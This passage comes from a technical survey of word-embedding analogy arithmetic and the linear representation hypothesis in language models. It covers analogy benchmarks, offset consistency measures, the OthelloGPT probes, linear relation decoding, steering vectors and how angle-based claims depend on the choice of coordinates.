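The first term measures how similar the candidate is to C, and the second measures how well it fits the offset. Suppose C is "banana", and its cosine is 0.8 with "bananas" and at most 0.5 with any other candidate. If the offset adds or subtracts at most 0.1 for any candidate, "bananas" has the highest score whatever relation the offset represents.

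Linzen measured this advantage with two simpler methods. One leaves out A and returns the word nearest to B + C. The other also leaves out B and returns the word nearest to C. He tested both on three sets of word2vec vectors, which differed in how many words on each side counted as a word's context during training.

| Context on each side | Full arithmetic | Ignoring A | Nearest neighbour of C |
|---|---|---|---|
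| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The full arithmetic scored higher than both simpler methods on every relation, so the offset does contribute something, though how much depends on the vectors. Vectors trained with the smallest context window had the lowest total score but the largest improvement over the simpler methods, so they are better evidence of consistent offsets than the vectors with higher scores.

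The result also depends on the relation. In vectors trained on five words of context, the nearest neighbour of C was the right answer for plurals 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right answer 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that singular and plural forms are close together.

Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from Greece to Athens is the offset from Athens to Greece with its sign changed, so a test of offsets alone should give the same score in both directions. Accuracy for well-known capitals fell from 0.90 when the answer was the country to 0.53 when it was the city. For American cities and states, it fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with changes in the nearest-neighbour method's score, so the difference probably comes largely from how crowded the area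 around the answer is.

The standard test has a partial defence. Levy and Goldberg pointed out in 2014 that if "Paris" and "France" differ mainly in that one is the capital of the other, they should be similar in other respects. Similarity within a pair is then part of what the parallelogram rule predicts. But it would also appear if the vectors grouped words by topic and had no consistent direction for capitals, and the test score can't distinguish these two possibilities.

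### Easier and harder relations

Average accuracy on the Google test also depends on its mix of questions. Capitals account for 5,030 of its 19,544 questions, while the relation between king and queen accounts for 506. In Linzen's vectors with five words of context, accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.90 across relations. It was low for currencies and adverbs, and high for capitals and comparatives such as "worse".

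The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS; Gladkova et al., 2016) has a more even mix of relations than the Google test. It contains 40 relations, ten from each of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation and about 98,000 questions. GloVe's reported accuracy is 75% on the Google test but below 30% on BATS. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) uses this contrast to show how much such results depend on the evaluation. The two figures come from separate papers, so differences in the vectors may explain part of the gap, but BATS also adds many relations that are harder than those in the Google test.

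Rogers and colleagues give the following accuracies for GloVe vectors on three of the four types. (They print the numbers with percent signs, apparently by mistake.)

| Type of relation | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student → students, strong → stronger | 0.59 |
| Facts about the world | Athens → Greece, dog → bark | 0.26 |
| Word formation | home → homeless, bake → baker | 0.08 |

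The fourth type covers relations of meaning such as synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work that found synonyms and opposites particularly difficult.

They attribute much of this variation to distance, because accuracy fell as the words in a question became less similar to each other. For nearly 40% of the questions that the arithmetic solved, D was among the ten nearest neighbours of C, whereas in over 40% of the low-accuracy questions it was more than 90 neighbours away. "Man" and "woman" occur with many of the same verbs, but "happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech and appear in different contexts. This is a correlation, and relations between close words may also have more regular offsets. It does show that a low score need not mean that the offsets are irregular, since the arithmetic may instead be picking one of the many words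 that are closer to C than D is.

For some relations, the rule could not work perfectly even with ideal vectors. Chicago and Springfield are both in Illinois. If one offset took every city exactly to its state, then

$$\text{Chicago}+o=\text{Illinois}=\text{Springfield}+o$$

and the two cities would have identical vectors. Opposites raise a different problem because the relation runs both ways. "Up" is the opposite of "down", and "down" is the opposite of "up", so a single offset would have to equal its own negative. Only the zero vector does, which would make all opposites identical. The same goes for synonyms. Approximate offsets are still possible for cities and states, since vectors for cities in the same state might differ only a little. For opposites, a dataset can produce partly parallel offsets if it always lists the positive word first, but the direction then represents positive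 versus negative and not oppositeness.

The test can also make the arithmetic look worse than it is. Excluding the question's words makes it impossible to answer "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" correctly, because the answer, "white", is one of those words. According to Rogers and colleagues, a method that learns from labelled examples can recover some relations that the arithmetic misses, so the vectors contain information about those relations in another form.

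### Measuring the offsets themselves

A more direct approach is to compare the offsets with each other and skip the search for a nearest word. For each of the $N$ word pairs in a relation, let $o_i$ be the offset scaled to length 1. The offset concentration score of Fournier and colleagues is the average cosine between these offsets:

$$\text{OCS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}o_i\cdot o_j$$

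A high score still doesn't show that the vectors match each country with its own capital. In an invented two-dimensional example, France = (0, 1), China = (0, −1), Paris = (10, 1) and Beijing = (10, −1). The offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing are identical, so their cosine is 1. Pairing each country with the wrong capital gives offsets of (10, −2) and (10, 2), and their cosine is still 0.92. Most of the agreement comes from the countries being in one place and the capitals in another.

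Fournier and colleagues therefore compare the real pairs with shuffled ones, which is a version of the permutation null. They keep the first words, reassign the second words so that no true pair remains, and compute the cosines between the new offsets. Their pairing consistency score is

$$\text{PCS}=\Pr(\text{cosine of two true offsets}>\text{cosine of two shuffled offsets})$$

averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that true offsets are always more parallel. In the example above, the concentration score is high for both pairings, but the true offsets are still more parallel than the shuffled ones.

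Several widely used sets of word vectors showed pairing consistency on BATS, though Fournier and colleagues conclude that separate clusters of first and second words may account for part of the success on standard tests. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the regularity as weak but above chance. The offsets for a relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The pairing consistency results are the best evidence for the weak form of the arithmetic claim, because the test does not exclude input words or favour close neighbours.

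Evidence from human judgements is also mixed. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the parallelogram model with people's ratings of how similar the relations in two word pairs are. The model matched the ratings better for some relations than for others. Chen and colleagues also found evidence of limits that come from the geometry of any vector space, which better training would not remove.

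### Why word counts produce offsets

Nobody designed word2vec to solve analogies, so the regularity must come from the text it learns from. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram training, in its usual form, approximately factorises a table of word co-occurrences. Each word $i$ has a vector $w_i$, each context word $j$ has a second vector $c_j$, and training makes

$$w_i\cdot c_j\approx \text{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

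up to a constant. $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is 0 if they do so exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. GloVe fits a similar table directly.

The approximation is loose in practice. Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and tried to reconstruct its vectors from the PMI table with a linear map. The correlation between real and reconstructed vectors averaged 0.643 for the 10,000 most frequent words and was 0.825 for "king", one of the best results.

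If the approximation holds, subtracting two word vectors gives

$$(w_{\text{queen}}-w_{\text{king}})\cdot c_j\approx\log\frac{P(j\mid\text{queen})}{P(j\mid\text{king})}$$

The offset therefore records, for every context word, the ratio of how often that word occurs near "queen" to how often it occurs near "king". Two offsets are equal if these ratios match for every context word. For example, if "she" occurs five times as often near "queen" as near "king", it would also have to occur five times as often near "woman" as near "man", and similarly for every other context word.

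Researchers have disagreed about why the ratios should match. Allen and Hospedales proposed in 2019 that "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen", meaning that similar words surround each combination. Fournier and Dunbar tested this on the same Wikipedia text and found that it doesn't explain why the arithmetic works. Only 16% of the word combinations that BATS would require occurred within a five-word window, although vectors trained with that window did about as well on analogies as expected. When the combinations did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely each pair paraphrased the first combination. The correct pair typically ranked in the millions.

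### A vocabulary of four words

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation. They assume that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, and that each attribute has an independent effect on which words occur together.

Two attributes, royal and female, are enough for the king and queen example. Let $r$ be 1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let $f$ be 1 for female words and −1 for male ones. The four possible combinations are man (−1, −1), woman (−1, 1), king (1, −1) and queen (1, 1). If all four words are equally common, the model sets

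$$M(i,j)=\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=(1+s_r\,r_ir_j)(1+s_f\,f_if_j)$$

The numbers $s_r$ and $s_f$, between 0 and 1, are the strengths of the two attributes. With invented strengths of 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, co-occurrence is multiplied by 1.6 when two words share royal status and by 0.4 when they differ in it. The factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. This gives the following table.

| M | man | woman | king | queen |
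|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Each row can serve as a vector for its word. Subtracting rows gives different offsets for the two pairs, but subtracting the logarithms of the rows gives the same offset for both.

| Offset | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
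| woman − man, from M | −0.64 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| queen − king, from M | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| woman − man, from log M | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| queen − king, from log M | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 |

The logarithm turns the product of the two attributes into a sum. Subtracting "king" from "queen" therefore cancels the royalty term and leaves the same gender difference as subtracting "man" from "woman".

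These four-number vectors can be compressed to two numbers. Because $r_ir_j$ and $f_if_j$ are always 1 or −1, one can write

$$\log M(i,j)=k+\gamma_r\,r_ir_j+\gamma_f\,f_if_j,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

where $k$ is the same for every pair of words. Here $\gamma_r\approx0.69$ and $\gamma_f\approx0.20$. If each word gets the vector $(\sqrt{\gamma_r}\,r,\ \sqrt{\gamma_f}\,f)$, the dot products reproduce the whole table of logarithms apart from the constant:

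- man = (−0.83, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.83, 0.45)
- king = (0.83, −0.45)
- queen = (0.83, 0.45)

Both offsets are now (0, 0.90), and king − man + woman is exactly "queen", even when the input words are allowed as answers. With any number of attributes, each still gets its own direction, and changing one always moves a word by the same vector.

### Four observations about real text

Korchinski and colleagues designed the model to explain four earlier observations:

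1. The analogy structure already appears in the top eigenvectors of M, the patterns that account for most of the table. In the model, when attributes have weak effects of similar strength, these patterns correspond to single attributes.
2. Analogies improve as the vectors get more dimensions, then stop improving. Each new dimension can add another attribute until all of them have one.
3. Vectors built from log M do better than vectors built from M, as in the four-word example. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words.
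4. Analogies survive when researchers remove the relevant word pairs from the corpus. One can delete every sentence that contains "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" or "actor" with "actress", and the gender offset is still there.

The fourth observation, from a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues, means that the offset doesn't depend on phrases such as "the king and queen". In the model, eight attributes give $2^8=256$ words and a table of 65,536 entries. Only 256 of those entries, or 0.4%, belong to pairs of words that differ in gender alone. After these are deleted, "king" still occurs with hundreds of other male and female words, and those entries are enough to determine the direction. The four-word vocabulary is too small for this, since the same deletion would affect a quarter of its table and make the offsets unequal. When Korchinski and colleagues removed such pairs from the Wikipedia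 counts, one relation at a time, accuracy hardly changed.

The model is very idealised. Real words have several senses, attributes can interact or form hierarchies, and cyclic concepts such as months need not produce parallel offsets. In its pure form, the model also predicts perfectly parallel offsets, whereas those in word2vec are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Korchinski and colleagues show that the structure still survives when they add random noise or remove most of the possible words. The model explains why a shared direction should exist, but does not predict how strong it will be for a given relation.

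A small calculation connects the ideal case to the measured one. Suppose every gender offset is the sum of a shared part $g$ and a part $e$ peculiar to the pair, such as the use of "queen" for a bee. If the peculiar parts are equally long and at right angles to $g$ and to each other, the cosine between two offsets is

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\|e\|^2}$$

A cosine of 0.3 would then mean that the shared part makes up 30% of each offset's squared length. Averaging ten offsets leaves $g$ unchanged but divides the squared length of the pair-specific part by ten, which raises the shared portion to about 81%. This may be why Mikolov and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points when they averaged ten example pairs instead of using one.

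### A real regularity and an overstated example

The evidence from word2vec and GloVe supports the weak form of the arithmetic claim. For many relations, correctly matched pairs have more parallel offsets than shuffled pairs, and co-occurrence statistics plausibly explain why. The strong form fails for most relations tested, and it cannot hold exactly for some, such as the relation between a city and its state or between a word and its opposite.

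The equation king − man + woman ≈ queen overstates how strong the effect is and how widely it applies. The test had to exclude "king" to make "queen" a likely answer, although the equation suggests that the arithmetic lands on or next to "queen". The example also relies on gender, which changes many pairs of words in a similar way and leaves the words in each pair close together. "Bake" and "baker" are just as clearly related, but the same arithmetic solved only 8% of the questions about word formation. These results all concern static embeddings, not the hidden states of large language models.

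## Relations as directions inside large language models

The analogy results for word2vec and GloVe come from tables with one vector per word. For the hidden states of large language models, researchers usually discuss the same idea as the linear representation hypothesis, which is broader than the claim about vector arithmetic. According to the hypothesis, a model represents any feature it tracks, such as the sentiment of a review, as a direction in its embedding space. The offset from masculine to feminine words would be one such direction.

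Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. They also found that these papers use it for several different claims.

### Strong, weak and causal forms

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features a network uses are directions. Researchers have refuted it by finding several clear counterexamples, including days of the week arranged in a circle.

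In its weak form, the claim is that some features are directions. No counterexample can refute this, because the claim doesn't specify which features. Lee and colleagues add that developers keep releasing models with new embedding spaces, so results for one model don't settle the matter for the next. The weak form is also too easy to confirm, since a single good example makes it true. This becomes a problem when researchers cite it to justify a linear probe or a steering vector for a feature that nobody has tested. Evidence that gender is a direction in the last layer of one model is very weak evidence that honesty is a direction in a middle layer of another.

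Park and colleagues proposed the causal form of the linear representation hypothesis in 2024. They started from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". According to the hypothesis, the offsets of all the concept's pairs lie along a shared direction, and one can measure the concept with a linear probe and change it by adding a vector to the hidden state.

Lee and colleagues argue that a testable version must name one feature, one model, one layer and one set of texts. With $h(x)$ as the hidden state for text $x$ and $y(x)$ as the correct value of the feature, the feature is linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

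$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The left side is the average error over the chosen texts, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error the researcher will accept. This version is a clear improvement because it can fail. It still needs the baselines that probes need, because an untrained network's error might also fall below $\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is large. The separate claim that the model uses the representation requires an intervention that changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

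### The same board described in two ways

A study of the board game Othello shows that whether a representation looks linear can depend on the choice of feature. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. Non-linear probes could still read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from its hidden states, but linear probes did poorly, so the board looked like a counterexample to the strong form.

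Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model and changed only the labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white.

| Method | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
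|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Always guess the most common state for that square and move number | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The product $mt$ is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Suppose the hidden state stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe gives the score $s(m,t)=am+ct+k$, so

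$$s(1,1)+s(-1,-1)=2k=s(1,-1)+s(-1,1)$$

The two cases on the left are black discs and the two on the right are white. If the probe scored every black disc above some threshold and every white disc below it, the left side would be larger. Therefore, no linear probe can separate the colours, but a non-linear probe can compute the product.

This also explains the 75%. Empty squares are the same under both descriptions, and they make up about 47% of the board on average over a full game. A probe that classified every empty square correctly but assigned disc colours at random would score about 73%.

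Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 game positions, they added a direction to the hidden states at every layer to flip one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. An earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the hidden states using a non-linear probe, left 0.12 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

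Part of the representation comes from attention heads in the first layer, which copy information about past moves from earlier positions in the sequence. This information is enough to determine which squares are empty, because a square stops being empty once someone plays on it. The heads' output for a move points almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine of −0.862.

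The board representation does not fully explain how OthelloGPT predicts legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also have simpler routes to the answer when few squares are left. Interventions still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors, so the board representation still affects the output at that stage.

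OthelloGPT is a toy model, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Their paper, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reports that all seven learned the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99% on a test that uses no labelled boards, and that the models' board features were very similar.

Relabelling the squares revealed linear directions in this case, but the freedom to relabel also makes the linearity hypothesis harder to test, because a researcher who finds no direction for one description of a feature can always try another. The Othello result is convincing because the new labels are simple and the directions also passed an intervention test.

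### Linear maps from a subject to its attribute

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at relations between things, such as a musician and an instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many layers of non-linear computation lie between its hidden state for "Davis" in a middle layer, $s$, and the final hidden state that produces the answer, $o$. They asked whether a single linear map per relation could replace all of that computation:

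$$o\approx \beta W s+b$$

They calculated $W$ from the model's own derivatives, which measure how much each coordinate of $o$ changes when a coordinate of $s$ changes slightly, and averaged these over eight examples. They did not train $W$ to predict the right answers, which avoids much of the usual worry that a probe has learned the task by itself. The number $\beta$ corrects for the map's tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

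The main tests used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and covered 47 relations. They included only facts that the model got right and compared only the first token of each answer. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. Agreement was below 6% for the relation between companies and their CEOs, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The model evidently gets those names in some way that the map doesn't capture. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible names may be too large for a linear code at a single layer.

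These results support vector arithmetic less strongly than they support the full map. An offset is the special case in which the map leaves $s$ unchanged and only adds $b$, and this version matched the model much less often. Applying the full map to the subject's static embedding also worked poorly, so the early layers must add information about the subject before a linear map can read it out.

To test causation, they used the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final hidden state $o'$ from a guitarist's prompt and changed the subject's hidden state by

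$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

using an approximate inverse. Relations with more faithful maps were also easier to edit (a correlation of 0.84), and edits usually succeeded more often than the map matched the model's answers. The derivatives already say which small changes move the output toward $o'$, so some success is built in. The finding is that this still works over a distance as large as that between two musicians. The layer and the form of the inverse were also chosen separately for each relation to make the edits work best.

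The maps can recover information that is missing from the model's output. In 11,891 prompts, Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and had the model complete the sentence a third time. The model's top answer was true in 2% of cases, while applying the relation's map to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer in 54%.

### Frequent pairs have better linear maps

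The difference between relations may come partly from training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis on 25 factual relations (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025). At eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence for OLMo, whose training data is public.

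The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together in the training data correlated at 0.82 with how often edits based on the relation's linear map succeeded. Counting subjects alone or objects alone gave lower correlations of 0.66 and 0.59. Success rates were above 90% once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a relation reached its threshold early or late in training.

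This fits the contrast between countries' largest cities, which have good linear maps, and company CEOs, which don't. But the evidence is a correlation in three models. Models also recall frequent facts more accurately, and this study did not limit its examples to correct answers, so some of the weak maps may reflect poor recall. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem in their CEO result by testing only facts that the model recalled correctly. Adding sentences about chosen pairs to the training data would show whether frequency itself makes the map more linear.

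### One vector that turns countries into capitals

A real offset appears in some cases. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, followed the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium as the model answered a question about the capital of Poland. They scored each layer's hidden state against the output vectors, as if it were the final hidden state. "Poland" was the top token up to layer 18. The feed-forward network in layer 19 then added a vector to the stream, and the top token became "Warsaw".

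If that vector stands for "capital of", it should work for other countries. Researchers tested this on nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which lead the model to predict "China" but contain nothing about capitals. When they replaced the output of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with vectors saved from the original run, "Beijing" became the top token.

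Across all countries, the correct capital city rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd on average and became the top token in 21.3% of cases. The most common failure, in about 37% of cases, was that the intervention had no real effect. The same procedure correctly capitalised 53.5% of words and put 7.8% of verbs into the past tense. In GPT-J, the effect was strong only for capitalisation.

This is better evidence of vector arithmetic in use than an analogy score, because the model produced the vector while answering an ordinary question. But the vector may not match countries to capitals precisely. It could promote capital cities in general while "China", still present in the stream, favours Chinese cities. Some errors fit this explanation, such as "Vienna" for Armenia. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations. When the answer was already in the prompt, removing these feed-forward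 layers reduced accuracy comparatively little, so the model seems to use them mainly to recall facts from training.

Whether offsets agree also matters for steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector averaged the differences between hidden states for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when those differences had higher cosine similarity with each other, and when the two kinds of answer were further apart along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Noisy examples would also make the differences disagree, so low agreement doesn't prove that the behaviour has a non-linear representation.

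### Parallelograms in the space that copying heads read

Hidden states contain much besides word meaning, including spelling, position and clues to the next token. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this other information was obscuring the parallelograms. They used two kinds of attention head they had found earlier. Concept heads copy the meaning of a previous word, and token heads copy its exact tokens. A head's combined value-output matrix determines what it copies, so the matrices of the concept heads should extract meaning and leave out much of the rest.

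Their procedure for Llama-2-7b had four steps:

1. Put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and save the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer.
2. Add up the value-output matrices of the top 80 concept heads, which gives a single matrix $L=\sum_h W_V^h W_O^h$.
3. Multiply every saved hidden state by $L$, then compute Athens − Greece + China.
4. Check whether the nearest word is "Beijing".

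Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 80% with this transformation and 47% with raw hidden states. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself did when given five examples and asked the same questions.

The test was stricter than the Google analogy test in allowing the question's own words as answers, which often caused errors in the grammatical tasks. But it was much easier in another way, because the only candidates were words from the same task. The currency task covers 30 countries, so it would have at most 60 candidates, whereas the Google test searches an entire vocabulary. The 80% is therefore not comparable with word2vec's scores, though it can fairly be compared with the 47%, since both methods were tested with the same candidates.

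The controls support the idea that different kinds of information occupy different parts of the space. The concept heads also did better on tasks about meaning than either the token heads or the sum of all the model's heads. The token heads did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both kinds of head worked for plural nouns, but only token heads worked for plural verbs, which have more to do with grammar than meaning. Neither kind did better than the sum of all heads on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

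Each head can use at most 128 directions, but the matrix summed over 80 heads covered all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues therefore kept only the matrix's strongest directions and repeated the test at the best layer for each task. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions, so the relevant information takes up a small part of the space.

$L$ comes from heads that the model uses for copying, not from training on analogies, so the result is good evidence that the structure exists in a space the model reads from. It doesn't show that the model solves analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, because the 80 heads are spread over several layers and no component applies their sum to a single hidden state.

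Opposites and many-to-one relations fail the parallelogram test whatever the transformation, because exact offsets would require "up" and "down", or Chicago and Springfield, to have the same vector. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues do not have this limitation, because a matrix can reverse one coordinate, which takes each opposite to the other, or discard whatever distinguishes Chicago from Springfield. A relation that fails the parallelogram test may therefore still be linear in the wider sense, and the failure is not evidence otherwise.

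### Analogies that fit another model's geometry

A model's answers can also follow the parallelogram rule in a space that the model doesn't use. Liu and colleagues gave 846 analogy problems to six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier study. They had 390 people rate how similar the relation in each completed pair was to the one in the question. Most of the models' answers received slightly higher ratings than the human ones, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale for GPT-5-mini. The advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the most common model and human answers.

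The models' answers also fitted parallelograms in GloVe's embedding space better than people's did. Ranking all 2.2 million words in GloVe's vocabulary by the parallelogram rule put 86% of the models' answers and 78% of the human answers in the top 0.1%. Ranking the words only by their similarity to the third word in the question put even more there, 89% and 84%. But the more a model's answer exceeded the human answers in parallelogram fit, the more it exceeded them in quality ratings, while greater similarity to the third word predicted a smaller advantage.

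Liu and colleagues tested whether the models compute with parallelograms. They measured how parallel the two offsets in each analogy were, first in GloVe and then in the hidden states of the four open models, and used the results to predict the human ratings.

| Vectors | Strength of prediction (standardised coefficient) |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.040 |
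| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 |

These figures come from words presented alone. Hidden states of words within the analogy predicted the ratings even less well. GloVe wasn't used to produce the models' answers, yet its geometry accounts for their quality better than the models' own hidden states do. So even when a geometry fits a system's behaviour, the system may not compute with that geometry.

The low coefficients are weaker evidence that the models lack parallelograms. They combine results from many layers, including some where the structure may be poor, and they come from the hidden states as a whole. Feucht and colleagues found that much of the structure the concept heads can read is hard to detect in raw hidden states. Repeating the rating analysis after applying their method to the hidden states would show whether the models' own parallelograms predict human judgements this poorly.

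### Angles that depend on the choice of coordinates

All these comparisons need some measure of nearness or angle, and the output step of a language model leaves that choice open. Treat vectors as columns, and let $h$ be the final hidden state and $u$ a token's output vector. For any invertible matrix $A$ and fixed vector $u_0$, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the change of coordinates

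$$u'=A(u-u_0),\qquad h'=A^{-\top}h$$

Here $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. The new scores are

$$h'\cdot u'=h\cdot u-h\cdot u_0$$

The last term is the same for every token, so softmax gives the same probabilities, but the angles between output vectors can change completely.

Suppose that in two dimensions the offset from masculine to feminine words is (1, 0) and the offset from English to French words is (1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71. Making the next word feminine without affecting its language requires adding to the hidden state a vector whose dot product is 1 with the gender offset and 0 with the language offset. That vector is (1, −1), which points in a different direction from the gender offset.

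Now choose

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two offsets become (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they are at right angles. The steering vector becomes (1, 0), the same as the gender offset. In these coordinates, the same direction represents the difference between the words and changes the output.

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product that makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, orthogonal to each other. The three parts of their causal form then describe the same direction, and adding that direction should change its concept without changing the probabilities for the others. In Llama 2 7B, they found such directions for gender, translation, plurals and capitals, among others, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

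Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer, because it assumes that a dot product with the output vectors turns the hidden state directly into scores. A hidden state in a middle layer still has to pass through more attention and feed-forward layers. In experiments, linear probes and steering usually work best in those middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give the same output probabilities or in none of them. This would make linearity less arbitrary than angles, but it doesn't extend the theory to the middle layers.

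Near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a model has learned to keep two concepts apart, because nearly all pairs of random directions in a high-dimensional space are close to right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$. Golechha and colleagues made this point in 2024. They also showed that whitening, which rescales a space so that its vectors vary equally in every direction, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not independent. A selective intervention is much better evidence, because a random direction is unlikely to change gender while leaving language unchanged.

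### Saying which changes leave a claim true

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about linear representations is incomplete until it states which changes of coordinates would leave it true. Different claims survive different changes:

| Change of coordinates | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Equal offsets, the dimension of a subspace |
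| Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Also cosines between offsets, and which points are nearest |
| Rotation and reflection, plus a shift | Also distances and the length of a steering vector |

The full 80-head matrix is invertible, so the transformation preserves every exact parallelogram in the raw hidden states and cannot create new exact ones. Accuracy rises from 47% to 80% because the parallelograms are only approximate, and the transformation changes which deviations count as large. Feucht and colleagues therefore found a better way of measuring nearness for this purpose.

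Yao and colleagues also distinguish offsets from probes. Under a change of coordinates $A$, an offset $v$ becomes $Av$, whereas a probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. Both have the same number of entries, and researchers often compute the cosine between them or add a probe's weights to the hidden state as a steering vector. These practices assume a particular inner product. In the two-dimensional example, a probe for the gender score would have the weights (1, 0), but adding (1, 0) to the hidden state would change the language too.

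The design of some parts of a model rules out claims about angles. In standard attention, for example, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score the same. It can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine isn't a property of what the model computes. This particular transformation doesn't affect the residual stream.

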